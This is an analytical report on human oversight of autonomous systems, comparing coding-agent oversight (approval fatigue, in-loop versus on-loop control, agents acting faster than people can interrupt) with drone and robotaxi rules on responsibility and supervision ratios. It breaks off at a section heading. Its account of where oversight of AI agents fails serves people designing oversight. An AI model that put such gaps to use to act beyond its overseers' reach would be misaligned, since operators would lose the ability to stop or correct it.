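# Human oversight of highly autonomous AI agents: how far operator responsibility and workload limits can apply

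## What does it mean to oversee a machine that acts on its own?

Human oversight of an automated system means that the machine largely runs itself while a person watches it and can step in when something goes wrong. People oversee drones, driverless cars, power plants and trading systems, and rules in those fields assign responsibility for the machine and sometimes limit how much one person may watch. Programmers have recently begun to oversee AI agents, which are software systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

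A programmer might have three coding agents open in three windows. One builds a new feature for a web page, another repairs a bug on the server, and the third writes tests. The repair agent stops to ask a question, and the programmer answers while the other two carry on. Then the web-page agent finishes, and the programmer reviews its work and asks for a dark theme as well. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) give this example in *ParallelPilot*. They interviewed 14 experienced users of such tools in June 2026, and eight usually ran three agents at once. The most each user had run at once ranged from three to eight, though one also described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. The users sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which window was doing which job.

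In *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), coding agents took about 155 actions an hour while they were working. The study collected logs from 43 people who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The logs contain 432,510 tool calls in 2,783 hours of agent working time. A tool call is one action, such as reading a file, changing it or running a command. Three agents working at that pace would take about 470 actions an hour, or one every eight seconds. The actions come in bursts, though. Half of all requests needed two tool calls or fewer, while one in a hundred needed 113 or more, and across all the sessions the agents spent most of the time idle, waiting for the person.

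In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) says he doubted that running several agents at once could help anyone, since a person can only review their code so fast, but he started doing it anyway. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's agent product Kiro, told Doerrfeld (2026) in *One engineer, 50 agents* that a single engineer on her team runs up to 50 at a time. If all 50 worked at the pace recorded in Zhu and colleagues' logs, together they would take more than two actions every second.

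### Agent, overseer, operating organisation, developer

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. For oversight, it matters just as much that the agent takes many steps without instructions for each. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction from a person led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, according to an AI model that read and classified the sessions. Whoever is responsible for an agent's work is therefore responsible for many decisions made by the agent or other people.

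An autonomous agent involves three parties. The developer is the company that builds the agent, such as Anthropic or OpenAI in the scene above. The operating organisation is the company or public body that runs the agent and employs the people who watch it. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the agent and step in. In the scene, this is the programmer, who may be a software developer by job title but did not develop the agent. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the first two parties the "provider" and the "deployer". As summarised in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority.

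One person can hold more than one of these roles. A freelance programmer, for example, is both the operating organisation and the overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer of an AI agent is commonly also its user. That person wants the job finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. A control-room worker at a power plant, by contrast, does not usually have a personal task that depends on the reactor.

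In everyday speech, an "operator" is the person at the console, but in aviation law the word often means the company. *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, a page of answers for drone users from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, defines a drone operator as any person or organisation that owns or rents the drone. The individual who flies it is the "remote pilot". A hobbyist is both, but when a pilot works for a drone company, only the company is the operator. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), another EU body, instead defines an operator as a trained individual with the authority to override the system's decisions. The sentence "the operator is responsible for safe operation" therefore puts the duty on a firm under the first definition and on one of its employees under the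 second. The terms "operating organisation" and "overseer" avoid this ambiguity.

### In the loop, on the loop, and review afterwards

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons, and machine learning. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, people's responses are used for further training. Writers now use the phrase for almost any arrangement that involves a person. Baum and Laux propose a stricter test based on what the person's contribution causes.

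If the bug has filled an online shop's database with duplicate orders, the agent repairing the server has to delete them.

With a human in the loop, the agent writes the deletion command and waits for the programmer to approve it. Baum and Laux call this person a "gate", because the process cannot produce its result without them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. With three busy agents and an action every eight seconds, this soon leads to approval fatigue, where the user has seen so many routine requests that they approve new ones without reading them.

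With a human on the loop, the agent deletes the orders as soon as it has written the command, while the programmer watches the log and can interrupt. The person is a "switch" who can redirect a process that runs without them. If the overseer falls asleep, the work stops when they are in the loop but continues when they are on the loop. Baum and Laux find the same distinction in an older scale that ranks automation by level. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time.

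As people gain experience with coding agents, they tend to move from approving actions in advance to interrupting the agent while it works. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent between stops). *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found interruptions in 4.5% of turns among open-source programmers who shared their logs. Such a low rate may mean that the agent rarely needed correcting or that nobody was watching it.

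Interruption also has limits. The median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, but the median tool call that Zhu and colleagues timed took 0.3 seconds. A programmer watching the log will usually see a deletion after it has happened, when pressing stop can only prevent the next command. So a person can be on the loop for a whole task and still be unable to stop most of the individual actions in it.

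Under full delegation with later review, the programmer hands over the job in the evening, the agent deletes the orders overnight, and the programmer reads the log the next morning. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, which can change how the agent behaves next time but not the decision it has already made. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work (2026)* describes a working case in which tutors read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. The feedback may improve later answers, but the students have already read the earlier ones.

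For Baum and Laux, what matters is whether the person can act before the result takes effect, not how much time has passed. If the agent prepares the deletion overnight but the database doesn't carry it out until the programmer approves it in the morning, the programmer can still prevent the harm twelve hours later.

One system can therefore have a human in the loop for some actions and not for others. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. It isn't useful to ask whether the car as a whole has a human in the loop. The same is true of an agent that may run tests freely but has to wait for approval before it changes customer orders.

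Putting somebody in the right place is also not enough. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz set out three conditions for an effective overseer: enough control over the system, access to the relevant information, and fitting intentions for the role. A programmer who can stop the agent but cannot tell what the deletion command will do lacks the relevant information. One who understands the command but whose bonus depends on finishing tonight may lack fitting intentions.

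### Operating limits and safe fallback

Emergency braking suggests that when nobody can react in time, people can also keep control by deciding beforehand what the machine may do. A person could still adjust how sensitive the brakes are or the distance at which they trigger. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate kind of oversight because the person judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, rather than judging single decisions.

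Operating limits are conditions, set in advance, outside which a system may not act. They can be places, speeds, sums of money or permissions. The agent in the shop might be allowed to read the order database but not delete from it, or to delete at most 20 rows before a person checks. These limits must hold without human intervention. The EDPS argues that a system needs safeguards that stop or change its actions in conditions it cannot handle, and that alert a person, even if the people in charge already know what those conditions are. In its example, software that decides welfare claims should hand a case to a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared.

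A safe fallback is a state that a system can reach by itself when something goes wrong. Many small drones have one. If the radio link to the pilot fails, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to its takeoff point and lands. No human is in the loop or on it during the return, since the pilot's commands no longer arrive. This still works because the drone can detect the lost signal, its designers know that being on the ground at the takeoff point is nearly always safe, and the drone can get there without help.

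The natural fallback for an AI agent is to halt. That is often fine, but an agent that halts halfway through deleting duplicate orders leaves the database only partly corrected. Database engineers can prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but this doesn't work for an email to a customer, which can't be undone once it is sent.

So oversight depends a good deal on which actions someone can undo. Doerrfeld reports that Kam's team at Amazon sorts its product decisions into "two-way doors", which are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors", which are hard to reverse and get more scrutiny. Operators can sort an agent's actions the same way. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If that share held for the three coding agents in the opening scene, they would take about four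 irreversible actions an hour, few enough for a person to read each request with some care. The estimate is rough, because an AI model classified the calls and nearly half of them came from software work. The share may be higher where agents handle money or medical records.

### What rules can certify and what they can limit

A regulator can certify three things: the person, through training, an examination or a licence; the organisation, by checking its procedures, staffing and record-keeping; and the machine, by testing its design. EU drone law uses all three in its highest-risk category, where the aircraft and the company that runs it each need a certificate, and the pilot, if there is one, may need a licence. Even for ordinary flights, the EU aviation agency, EASA, treats the company's paperwork separately from the pilot's skills, as the title of its guidance, *Drone Operator Registration,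 Authorisations and Pilot Competency*, suggests.

None of these certificates can replace another. An employer can assign even a skilled pilot too many aircraft, and a drone's return-home function can fail even when the employer is careful.

Rules can also limit the hours a person works, the number of machines that person watches at once (the supervision ratio), and what the machines may do (their operating limits). The first two protect the overseer's attention, while operating limits reduce the need for it. The supervision ratio is the least familiar of the three and probably the hardest to set, because the number of machines is a poor measure of the work they create. Three agents that each ask a question every minute may tire a person more than 50 that each ask one a day.

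Two questions underlie all such rules: who is responsible when the machine does harm, and whether anyone can really supervise it. A law or contract can settle the first by naming someone. The second depends on human attention, on what the overseer can see, and on the time budget, which is the time between the first noticeable sign of trouble and the harm. The shop can name the programmer as responsible for its order database, so customers know whom to blame if the wrong orders disappear. But if they disappear in 0.3 seconds, the programmer has no chance to save them.

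## Who is responsible for a drone that flies itself?

A small drone can follow a planned route, hold its position in the wind and return home without anyone touching the controls, but US law still requires it to have a pilot. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in 2016, covers most commercial flights by drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). Section 107.19 makes a "remote pilot in command" directly responsible for each flight and gives that person final authority over it. If a client wants aerial photographs on a windy day, for example, the pilot can refuse to fly because the conditions seem unsafe.

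Section 107.12 requires the pilot to hold a certificate, which newcomers earn by passing a written exam. *Task B. Operating Rules*, a chapter of an online textbook from Middle Tennessee State University, lists the exam topics on operating rules, including the pilot's responsibility and authority, departing from the rules in an emergency, reckless flying, alcohol and drugs, keeping the drone in sight, and the ban on operating several drones at once. The exam also covers subjects such as airspace and weather. Because there is no flying test, the certificate shows that someone knows the rules, but not that they can handle a drone well, let alone keep track of several.

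Section 107.35, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, bars anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time. (A visual observer helps the pilot by watching the drone in the sky.) So the law fixes the supervision ratio at one drone per person. Section 107.31 also requires the crew to keep the drone in sight, which would make it hard to watch two drones on different routes even if section 107.35 allowed it.

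Part 107 puts few duties on the pilot's employer. DRONELIFE (2025) points out that all responsibility fell on the individual pilot, even one flying for a company. Waivers of the rules also had to be in one person's name, which made them awkward for a whole company to rely on.

### Fifty drones under one pilot

A delivery company with 50 drones in the air would need 50 pilots under section 107.35. The FAA can waive that rule if it finds that the flights can be safe under the conditions it attaches. In May 2025 it granted waiver 107W-2025-01959 to Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The waiver let one Wing pilot fly up to 50 drones at once until 31 August that year. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) attaches 22 special conditions, which largely explain why one pilot was allowed to fly so many drones.

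The first eight conditions deal mainly with responsibility and paperwork. A named "Responsible Person" answers to the FAA for the safety of the operation, keeps lists of the pilots and drones, and must make sure the pilots know and follow the terms. The pilot in command has separate duties, so even under Part 107 two people answer for these flights. Condition 9 requires Wing to use the crew it described in its application. The waiver doesn't give the size of that crew, so more than one person may be watching each pilot's 50 drones.

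Condition 10 contains the limit of 50 drones. They must be of the model named in the application, and the pilot must control them through one combined system with backup flight controls and radio links. Each drone must carry an independent flight termination system, which lets it come down safely inside the operating area if the control system fails. Someone has to check this system before every flight, along with the geofence, a software boundary that keeps the drone inside a set area. A fault in one drone must not affect the others. The drones must stay below 200 feet, or below 400 feet if Wing files a notice to warn other pilots (condition 11). They may fly only in areas open only to people taking part in the operation.

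Condition 12 requires the pilot to survey the site, check that the control signal is strong enough along the whole route, and program the routes in advance, though manual flying is allowed where necessary. The geofence must follow the edge of the property or the controlled area, and the drone must stay inside it even when returning home by itself. The pilot must also notify any non-participants inside the operating area, which is odd given the rule that restricts access to participants.

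Conditions 13 to 15 require an operations manual, a safety briefing and training, including in what to do when something goes wrong. But training flights have to follow the ordinary Part 107 rules, which limit a pilot to one drone at a time, so a Wing pilot could not practise with 50 real drones in the air before doing it on the job. Under condition 16, the drones first fly to set points on their routes and hold there until someone confirms by sight that they are in the right place. The next two conditions require a receiver that picks up the positions of nearby crewed aircraft, and lights on every drone.

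Condition 19 requires the control station to display eight things about each drone in real time: altitude, position, direction, ground speed, control signal strength, navigation signal quality, battery, and distance from the station. With 50 drones in the air, that makes 400 changing readings, more than anyone can follow, so the station must also sound or show an alert when a drone performs badly, leaves its geofence or loses its control link, or when an intruder appears. It must have automatic emergency actions set up, such as returning home, descending or holding position. The last three conditions cover maintenance, radio equipment and location, and restrict the flights to the places named in the application.

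If three drones lose their control links in the same minute, the pilot gets three alerts, but each drone can carry out its own safe fallback inside a fence and over ground closed to the public, so the pilot's attention is only a backup. Over a housing estate, the same drones might come down in gardens or on a road, and the company would need to account much better for where they land. The figure of 50 therefore doesn't apply to deliveries over homes. It is also weak evidence about human attention, since none of the 22 conditions limits the pilot's hours or requires a test of how many alerts one person can handle.

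Matternet, another drone delivery company, moved from 3 drones to 20 at a test site. The difference between 20 and 50 probably reflects the two companies' equipment and sites more than anything known about their pilots. A report by Anzen on the FAA's website takes a more systematic approach, basing the ratio of people to aircraft on a task analysis, which breaks down the crew's work, and then using simulations and flight tests to check it.

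Companies may soon find waivers easier to get. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) describes an April 2026 notice in which the FAA explained how it will use a broader power that Congress gave it in 2024. The FAA can now waive any of its regulations for certain drone flights without the company having to show a public benefit, as long as the company shows that the flights would not reduce safety or would be as safe as the rule requires. The FAA listed four grounds for using the power, including a new technology or type of operation, and a single ground can be enough.

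### Part 108 moves responsibility to the company

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly "beyond visual line of sight", too far away for the crew to see. The rules would replace a case-by-case waiver process that the FAA called cumbersome. According to the FAA (2025), the rules would make such flights routine for package delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses.

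Part 108 is still only a proposal, and the final text may differ. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent a final version to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, on 10 July 2026, and that its content was not public. AVweb reports that the office has been reviewing it since then, and that Congress has given the FAA until 7 December to issue the rule. The only public sign of what the FAA was reconsidering came in January 2026, when it reopened comments on two subjects that don't affect who needs a pilot's certificate: which aircraft should give way, and the devices that make crewed aircraft visible to drones.

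Under the proposal, a company would need a permit for lower-risk flights or an operating certificate for larger fleets and heavier or faster drones. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, it would also need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security and for making sure staff are properly trained, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate, so the company would judge whether a coordinator is competent. Both would need a government security check, which could include fingerprints and a criminal records search.

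Pilot Institute, an online flight school, quotes the FAA's description of the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority" over the safe operation of all the company's drones. Section 107.19 uses almost the same words for the pilot of a single drone. So the proposal still gives a named individual final authority, but moves it from the person watching the aircraft to a manager.

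Flight coordinators would also have less control over each drone than a pilot has. The FAA calls this arrangement "simplified user interaction". As a human on the loop, the coordinator gives high-level commands, and the drone's own systems fly it and keep it stable in bad weather or when equipment fails.

The company would take over much of the licence's former role. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that companies would have to design their own training programmes, keep detailed records and make sure staff are qualified and fit for duty. Nilsson (2025) adds in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that the training must cover the regulations, the aircraft's limits and flights in controlled airspace. According to Pilot Institute, a coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the particular model of drone, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current.

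The record-keeping requirement could be one of the more useful parts of the proposal. For every flight, the company would record the time, the duration and the names of the staff assigned to it. The FAA could use these records to work out how many drones a coordinator had in the air at any given minute, such as just before a crash. Companies would also have to report lost control links, unplanned landings and any damage above $500.

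### How many drones, and for how many hours?

Part 107 sets a numerical limit on how many drones one person may fly at once, which the proposed Part 108 replaces with a standard. As Nilsson summarises section 108.210(b), a company must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage, both in normal conditions and in an emergency. The emergency requirement is the harder one to meet. A coordinator might easily watch 30 drones on a calm afternoon but be unable to cope when a thunderstorm reaches all 30 at once, so the limit has to be low enough for the thunderstorm.

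Three parties would help decide how many drones each coordinator oversees. Under section 108.720, the drone's manufacturer has to state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its manual, Pilot Institute reports. The company operating the drones then decides how many to assign to each coordinator, and the FAA reviews plans to fly several drones at once on a case-by-case basis. The manufacturer knows how often its drones raise an alert, but not how busy the customer's control room is or what lies under the routes. It also has a commercial reason to state a high ratio, because a drone that needs fewer staff is cheaper to run. Much therefore depends on how closely the FAA checks the manual and the company's plans.

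The proposal does set some numerical limits, but they apply to a company's fleet. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active aircraft, a surveying company 25 and a farming company 10. These caps limit how much harm a lightly regulated company can do. They don't limit each coordinator's workload, since a delivery company could divide its 100 drones among ten coordinators or, if the FAA agreed, among two. Larger fleets need an operating certificate, which often has no cap.

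According to Pilot Institute's summary, proposed section 108.330 would limit work to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and require 10 continuous hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. Part 107 has no such limits. A coordinator could still work three 14-hour days in a row, followed by an eight-hour day. Limits on working hours prevent exhaustion, but a person's attention to a screen where little is happening can fade long before the end of a 14-hour shift.

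EU drone law gave the company a formal role earlier. Regulation 2019/947 puts duties on the drone operator, usually a company, as well as on the remote pilot. For many riskier flights, the company submits a risk assessment to the national aviation authority, which can review a plan for one pilot to fly several drones as part of that assessment. The company must name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the flight is autonomous, assign each of the pilot's safety tasks to somebody. The US proposal, by contrast, drops the pilot role for all flights under the new rules.

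### The dispute over the pilot's certificate

The FAA's main reason for dropping the certificate is that automation has changed the job. In a passage quoted by Commercial UAV News, it wrote that with growing autonomy "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". It also argued that the traditional certificate assumes a person on board who controls the aircraft, watches for other aircraft and talks to air traffic control, which doesn't describe a coordinator at a desk. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 American transport unions, opposes the change. Its letter *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight” Commercial* (2025) cites the FAA's second argument and responds that many of these tasks stay at least partly with the person on the ground.

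The FAA's argument is stronger against requiring a test of flying skill than against requiring the Part 107 certificate that drone pilots now hold. The Part 107 exam covers airspace, emergencies and the rules, not flying skill, and a coordinator still needs most of that knowledge. The FAA seems to agree, since its proposal requires companies to teach it. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the FAA should test coordinators on it with a standard exam or leave the checking to employers, who need to fill shifts quickly.

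Pilot Institute pointed out that aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow airline flights from the ground, need a certificate and 200 hours of training at an approved facility (DroneXL, 2025). The FAA already certifies these people, who oversee flights without touching the controls, so the lack of a cockpit cannot by itself justify dropping certification for people who oversee drones. The school sells pilot training and has an interest in the outcome, but the comparison still holds. A better defence of the proposal would be that most drones carry parcels while airliners carry people. That defence is weaker for the largest drones the proposal allows, which weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their load.

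The unions also object to the five-hour experience requirement. They write that airlines and charter companies require at least 25 hours of commercial flying alongside a check pilot, whereas a coordinator's five hours could all come from training flights. They want the FAA to test working coordinators regularly, as airlines do with their pilots.

Some critics would accept less than a licence. In the *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* (2025), the American association of aircraft owners and pilots (AOPA) and nine other groups ask for standard licensing or, failing that, one defined training standard that every company must follow. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, opposes removing the remote pilot role altogether, even though doing so could lower its staffing costs. At a minimum, it wants coordinators to have training like that of the control-room specialists who oversee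 helicopter ambulance flights. A common standard would address much of the concern about employers assessing their own staff, and companies could still do the teaching.

DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), which summarises the public comments, reports that industry groups and many drone companies also objected to the simplified controls because they saw the proposal as a ban on manual flying. They argued that it would remove human intervention as a last defence and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. This complaint is persuasive for a company that inspects bridges with one drone and one expert pilot, but less so for a fleet. A coordinator who takes manual control of one drone out of 50 stops watching the other 49, so human intervention becomes a weaker defence as each person supervises more drones.

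The new model could also be hard on small companies. Under Part 107, one person with a certificate and a drone can start a business. DLA Piper reports that industry organisations worried that the new model's safety management systems and company-level approvals would burden small companies and public safety agencies.

For a large fleet, though, there is a good case for making the company responsible, because it decides how many drones a coordinator watches, how long the shift lasts and which drones to buy. A pilot's licence gives little power over any of these. But the coordinator may lose the authority that came with the licence. Under Part 107, a remote pilot who thinks a flight is unsafe has the final say. A coordinator who thinks 30 drones are too many could point to section 108.210(b), but would first have to persuade the supervisor, whom the company appoints.

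## Who is responsible for a car with no driver?

A driverless taxi reaches a street that firefighters have blocked. It stops and sends a help request to a control centre, where someone looks through the taxi's cameras and suggests a way round. News reports often call this person a "remote operator", but that term covers three jobs with very different powers.

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, using live video from the car. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, defines anyone who does even part of this work in real time as a remote driver. A remote driver can fairly be held responsible for most of what a driver in the car is responsible for, but not for harm caused by frozen video or a delayed signal.

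A remote assistant advises a car that keeps driving itself. Under the California definition, the assistant can give the car information, set it a new goal or tell it to make a safe stop. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, compared its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. An assistant who tells a driverless taxi that the next lane is open can be held responsible if that is wrong, but hardly for what happens when a child runs into the road a minute later, when the assistant is already helping another car.

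A fleet supervisor oversees the whole service, including how many cars are out, how many assistants are on duty, and what happens after a crash. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will call in more staff or offer fewer cars if necessary. Whoever makes that decision can take responsibility for an overloaded control room, but an assistant cannot.

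### Germany: a Technical Supervisor and a remote driver

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since July 2021, created the post of Technical Supervisor. A car that drives itself with nobody at the wheel must have a Supervisor, who must be a human being, not a company. The Supervisor can switch off the car's self-driving function and approve a manoeuvre.

Suppose the only way past the fire engine crosses a solid white line. The car stops safely, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the data needed to judge it. If the Supervisor approves, the car carries it out. The Supervisor must also respond to the car's fault reports and contact the passengers after a safe stop. These duties begin with a signal from the car, so the Supervisor doesn't have to watch the road constantly.

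A 2022 regulation requires a Supervisor to have an engineering degree or a technician's diploma in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the type of vehicle. No rule limits how many cars one Supervisor can oversee.

The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, bears the main liability after a crash. The keeper owes compensation up to a cap even when not at fault, and must buy insurance that also covers the Supervisor. An injured person can also sue the Supervisor, but must prove negligence.

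Remote driving has had its own regulation in Germany since 1 December 2025. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's guide to the new rules, explains that they run for a five-year trial period and treat the remote driver as the vehicle's driver while that person controls it. German law therefore presumes that the remote driver was at fault unless the driver can show otherwise.

Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years, complete special training and meet the fitness standards for people who drive passengers. They must also work for the vehicle's keeper, so the owner of an ordinary car can't hire an outside service to drive it home remotely. The vehicle needs approval from the federal motor authority, and from the state for the area where it will drive. It may not exceed 80 km/h.

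Even a short delay matters in remote driving because the vehicle keeps moving without control. The German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), an earlier draft of the rules, defines "travel delay" as the distance the vehicle covers this way while data is in transit. At 80 km/h, a quarter-second delay means about 5.5 metres, not counting the driver's reaction time. If the connection fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop.

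Bird & Bird's account of the regulation mentions no explicit cap on vehicles per driver, but someone steering one van through traffic can't steer another. The draft required enough qualified drivers to be available before the state approved an area. Bird & Bird also point out that some of a driver's ordinary duties make little sense for a remote driver, who can't put out a warning triangle after a breakdown or wait at the scene of an accident. Germany rewrote such duties for the Technical Supervisor but not for the remote driver.

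### Britain: duties for companies, immunity for the person in the seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places most of the responsibility on two kinds of company. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer, is responsible for how the car drives and must keep it at the standard required for government approval. If the car can travel with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must also take general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. In the case of the blocked street, the self-driving entity is responsible for making sure the car stops properly, and the operator for getting it help afterwards.

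Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, with a person in the driving seat. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If it runs a red light, the user has committed no offence. The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. The user still has duties unrelated to the driving, such as having insurance.

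Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays injured people first and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash, so the injured don't have to work out which company was at fault. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for the companies to hide or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured.

The Act gives remote staff no personal licence and sets no supervision ratio. It leaves the training and staffing of control rooms to later regulations and to the conditions of each operator's licence. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger services starting from spring 2026. At the end of 2026, the British design is settled in outline, but the rules on an overseer's workload are still to come.

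### France: authorisation for each person

In France, only an authorised person with a driving licence for the vehicle's category may carry out a "remote intervention". *Automated road transport systems* (2024), the French Ministry for Transportation's non-binding guide to rules made in 2021 and 2022, defines the term broadly to include switching the system on or off, ordering or interrupting a manoeuvre, approving one that the vehicle proposes, and changing the vehicle's route or stops.

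The French rules separate the operator, who carries out interventions, from the supervisor, who is responsible for checking that operators follow the procedures. If an operator sends a bus down a closed road, investigators can ask whether the operator broke the procedure and whether the supervisor should have noticed earlier lapses. Some remote tasks fall outside the definition of an intervention but still affect safety, and staff who do them need authorisation under the company's safety management system.

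According to the ministry's guide, the automated system does all the driving, even when an operator's order overrides its plan, and it "retains responsibility" for carrying out the manoeuvre. But a machine can't stand trial or pay damages. Under the French rules of 2021, prosecutors can charge the manufacturer if its fault causes a death or injury while the system is driving, and the vehicle's insurer compensates the victim.

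These rules, still in force in late 2026, do not set a number of vehicles per operator. Instead, if a service relies on remote intervention, the company must include it in the safety demonstration, which is the evidence that the whole service can run safely on its route.

### California's rules for remote staff

In California, the manufacturer is the main party that answers to the state. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that, since 1 July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. If the problems are serious, the state can limit the size of the company's fleet or where it drives, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

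Requirements for people in the control room vary greatly by job. A remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a licence, a nearly clean driving record and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must give the driver's name to the state and explain how it will prevent fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also keep to truckers' limits on working hours.

A remote assistant needs training for each type of request, a certificate from the company and a valid driving licence, which does not have to be American. The assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police or firefighters. But the section on assistants neither requires a fatigue plan nor limits hours. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same rules to commercial services as well as tests.

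Neither job has a limit on cars per person. The company only has to tell the state how it works out the number of assistants it needs at a given time. That allows for fleets that rarely need help, but it lets the company decide how many assistants are enough.

### What robotaxi companies told Congress

Waymo's safety chief confirmed at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the people advising its cars work in the Philippines (The Straits Times, *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*, 2026). The day before, Senator Edward J. Markey had written to Waymo and six other companies to ask who these workers were and how often they stepped in. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) summarises the replies and some later correspondence.

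| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | Can staff move the vehicle directly? | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | No | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | No | 7¾-hour shifts, with a 10-minute break every 75 minutes |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | No | Not given |
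| Nuro | US | US | No | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Yes, at up to 10 mph | About 7½ hours at the desk |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | Can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Typically 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | US | Yes, country not stated | No | Not given |

Tesla's staff come closest to driving, because as a last resort they can take direct control of a stuck car, starting from a standstill, and move it out of a bad position. In California, this steering and braking would seem to make them remote drivers, but the service Tesla described to Markey runs in Texas. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used its 2 mph tool outside training.

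Waymo was also the only company to give a total number of staff. It had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, and more than 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars for each assistant, although some are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo's 400,000 paid trips a week come to about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty.

Press estimates are very different from Waymo's own figures. In 2025 Future Transport News reported a talk in which Siddartha Khastgir, a researcher at the University of Warwick, said that Waymo was believed to have one operator per car, which would have meant thousands of people on duty. The estimate may include other staff, such as cleaners or roadside crews, but it can't be right for the assistants alone if Waymo's figures are even roughly accurate.

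Waymo's figures still don't show how hard its assistants work. The assistants wait in a common pool instead of watching particular cars. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. Waymo added that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. To calculate an assistant's workload, a regulator would need to know how many requests remain and how long each takes. All seven companies declined to say how often their staff step in, and Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as a trade secret.

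Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6% as the cars have learned to do it themselves. The total number of remote interactions is unknown, so 6% could still be a large number.

### The attempt to set a ratio

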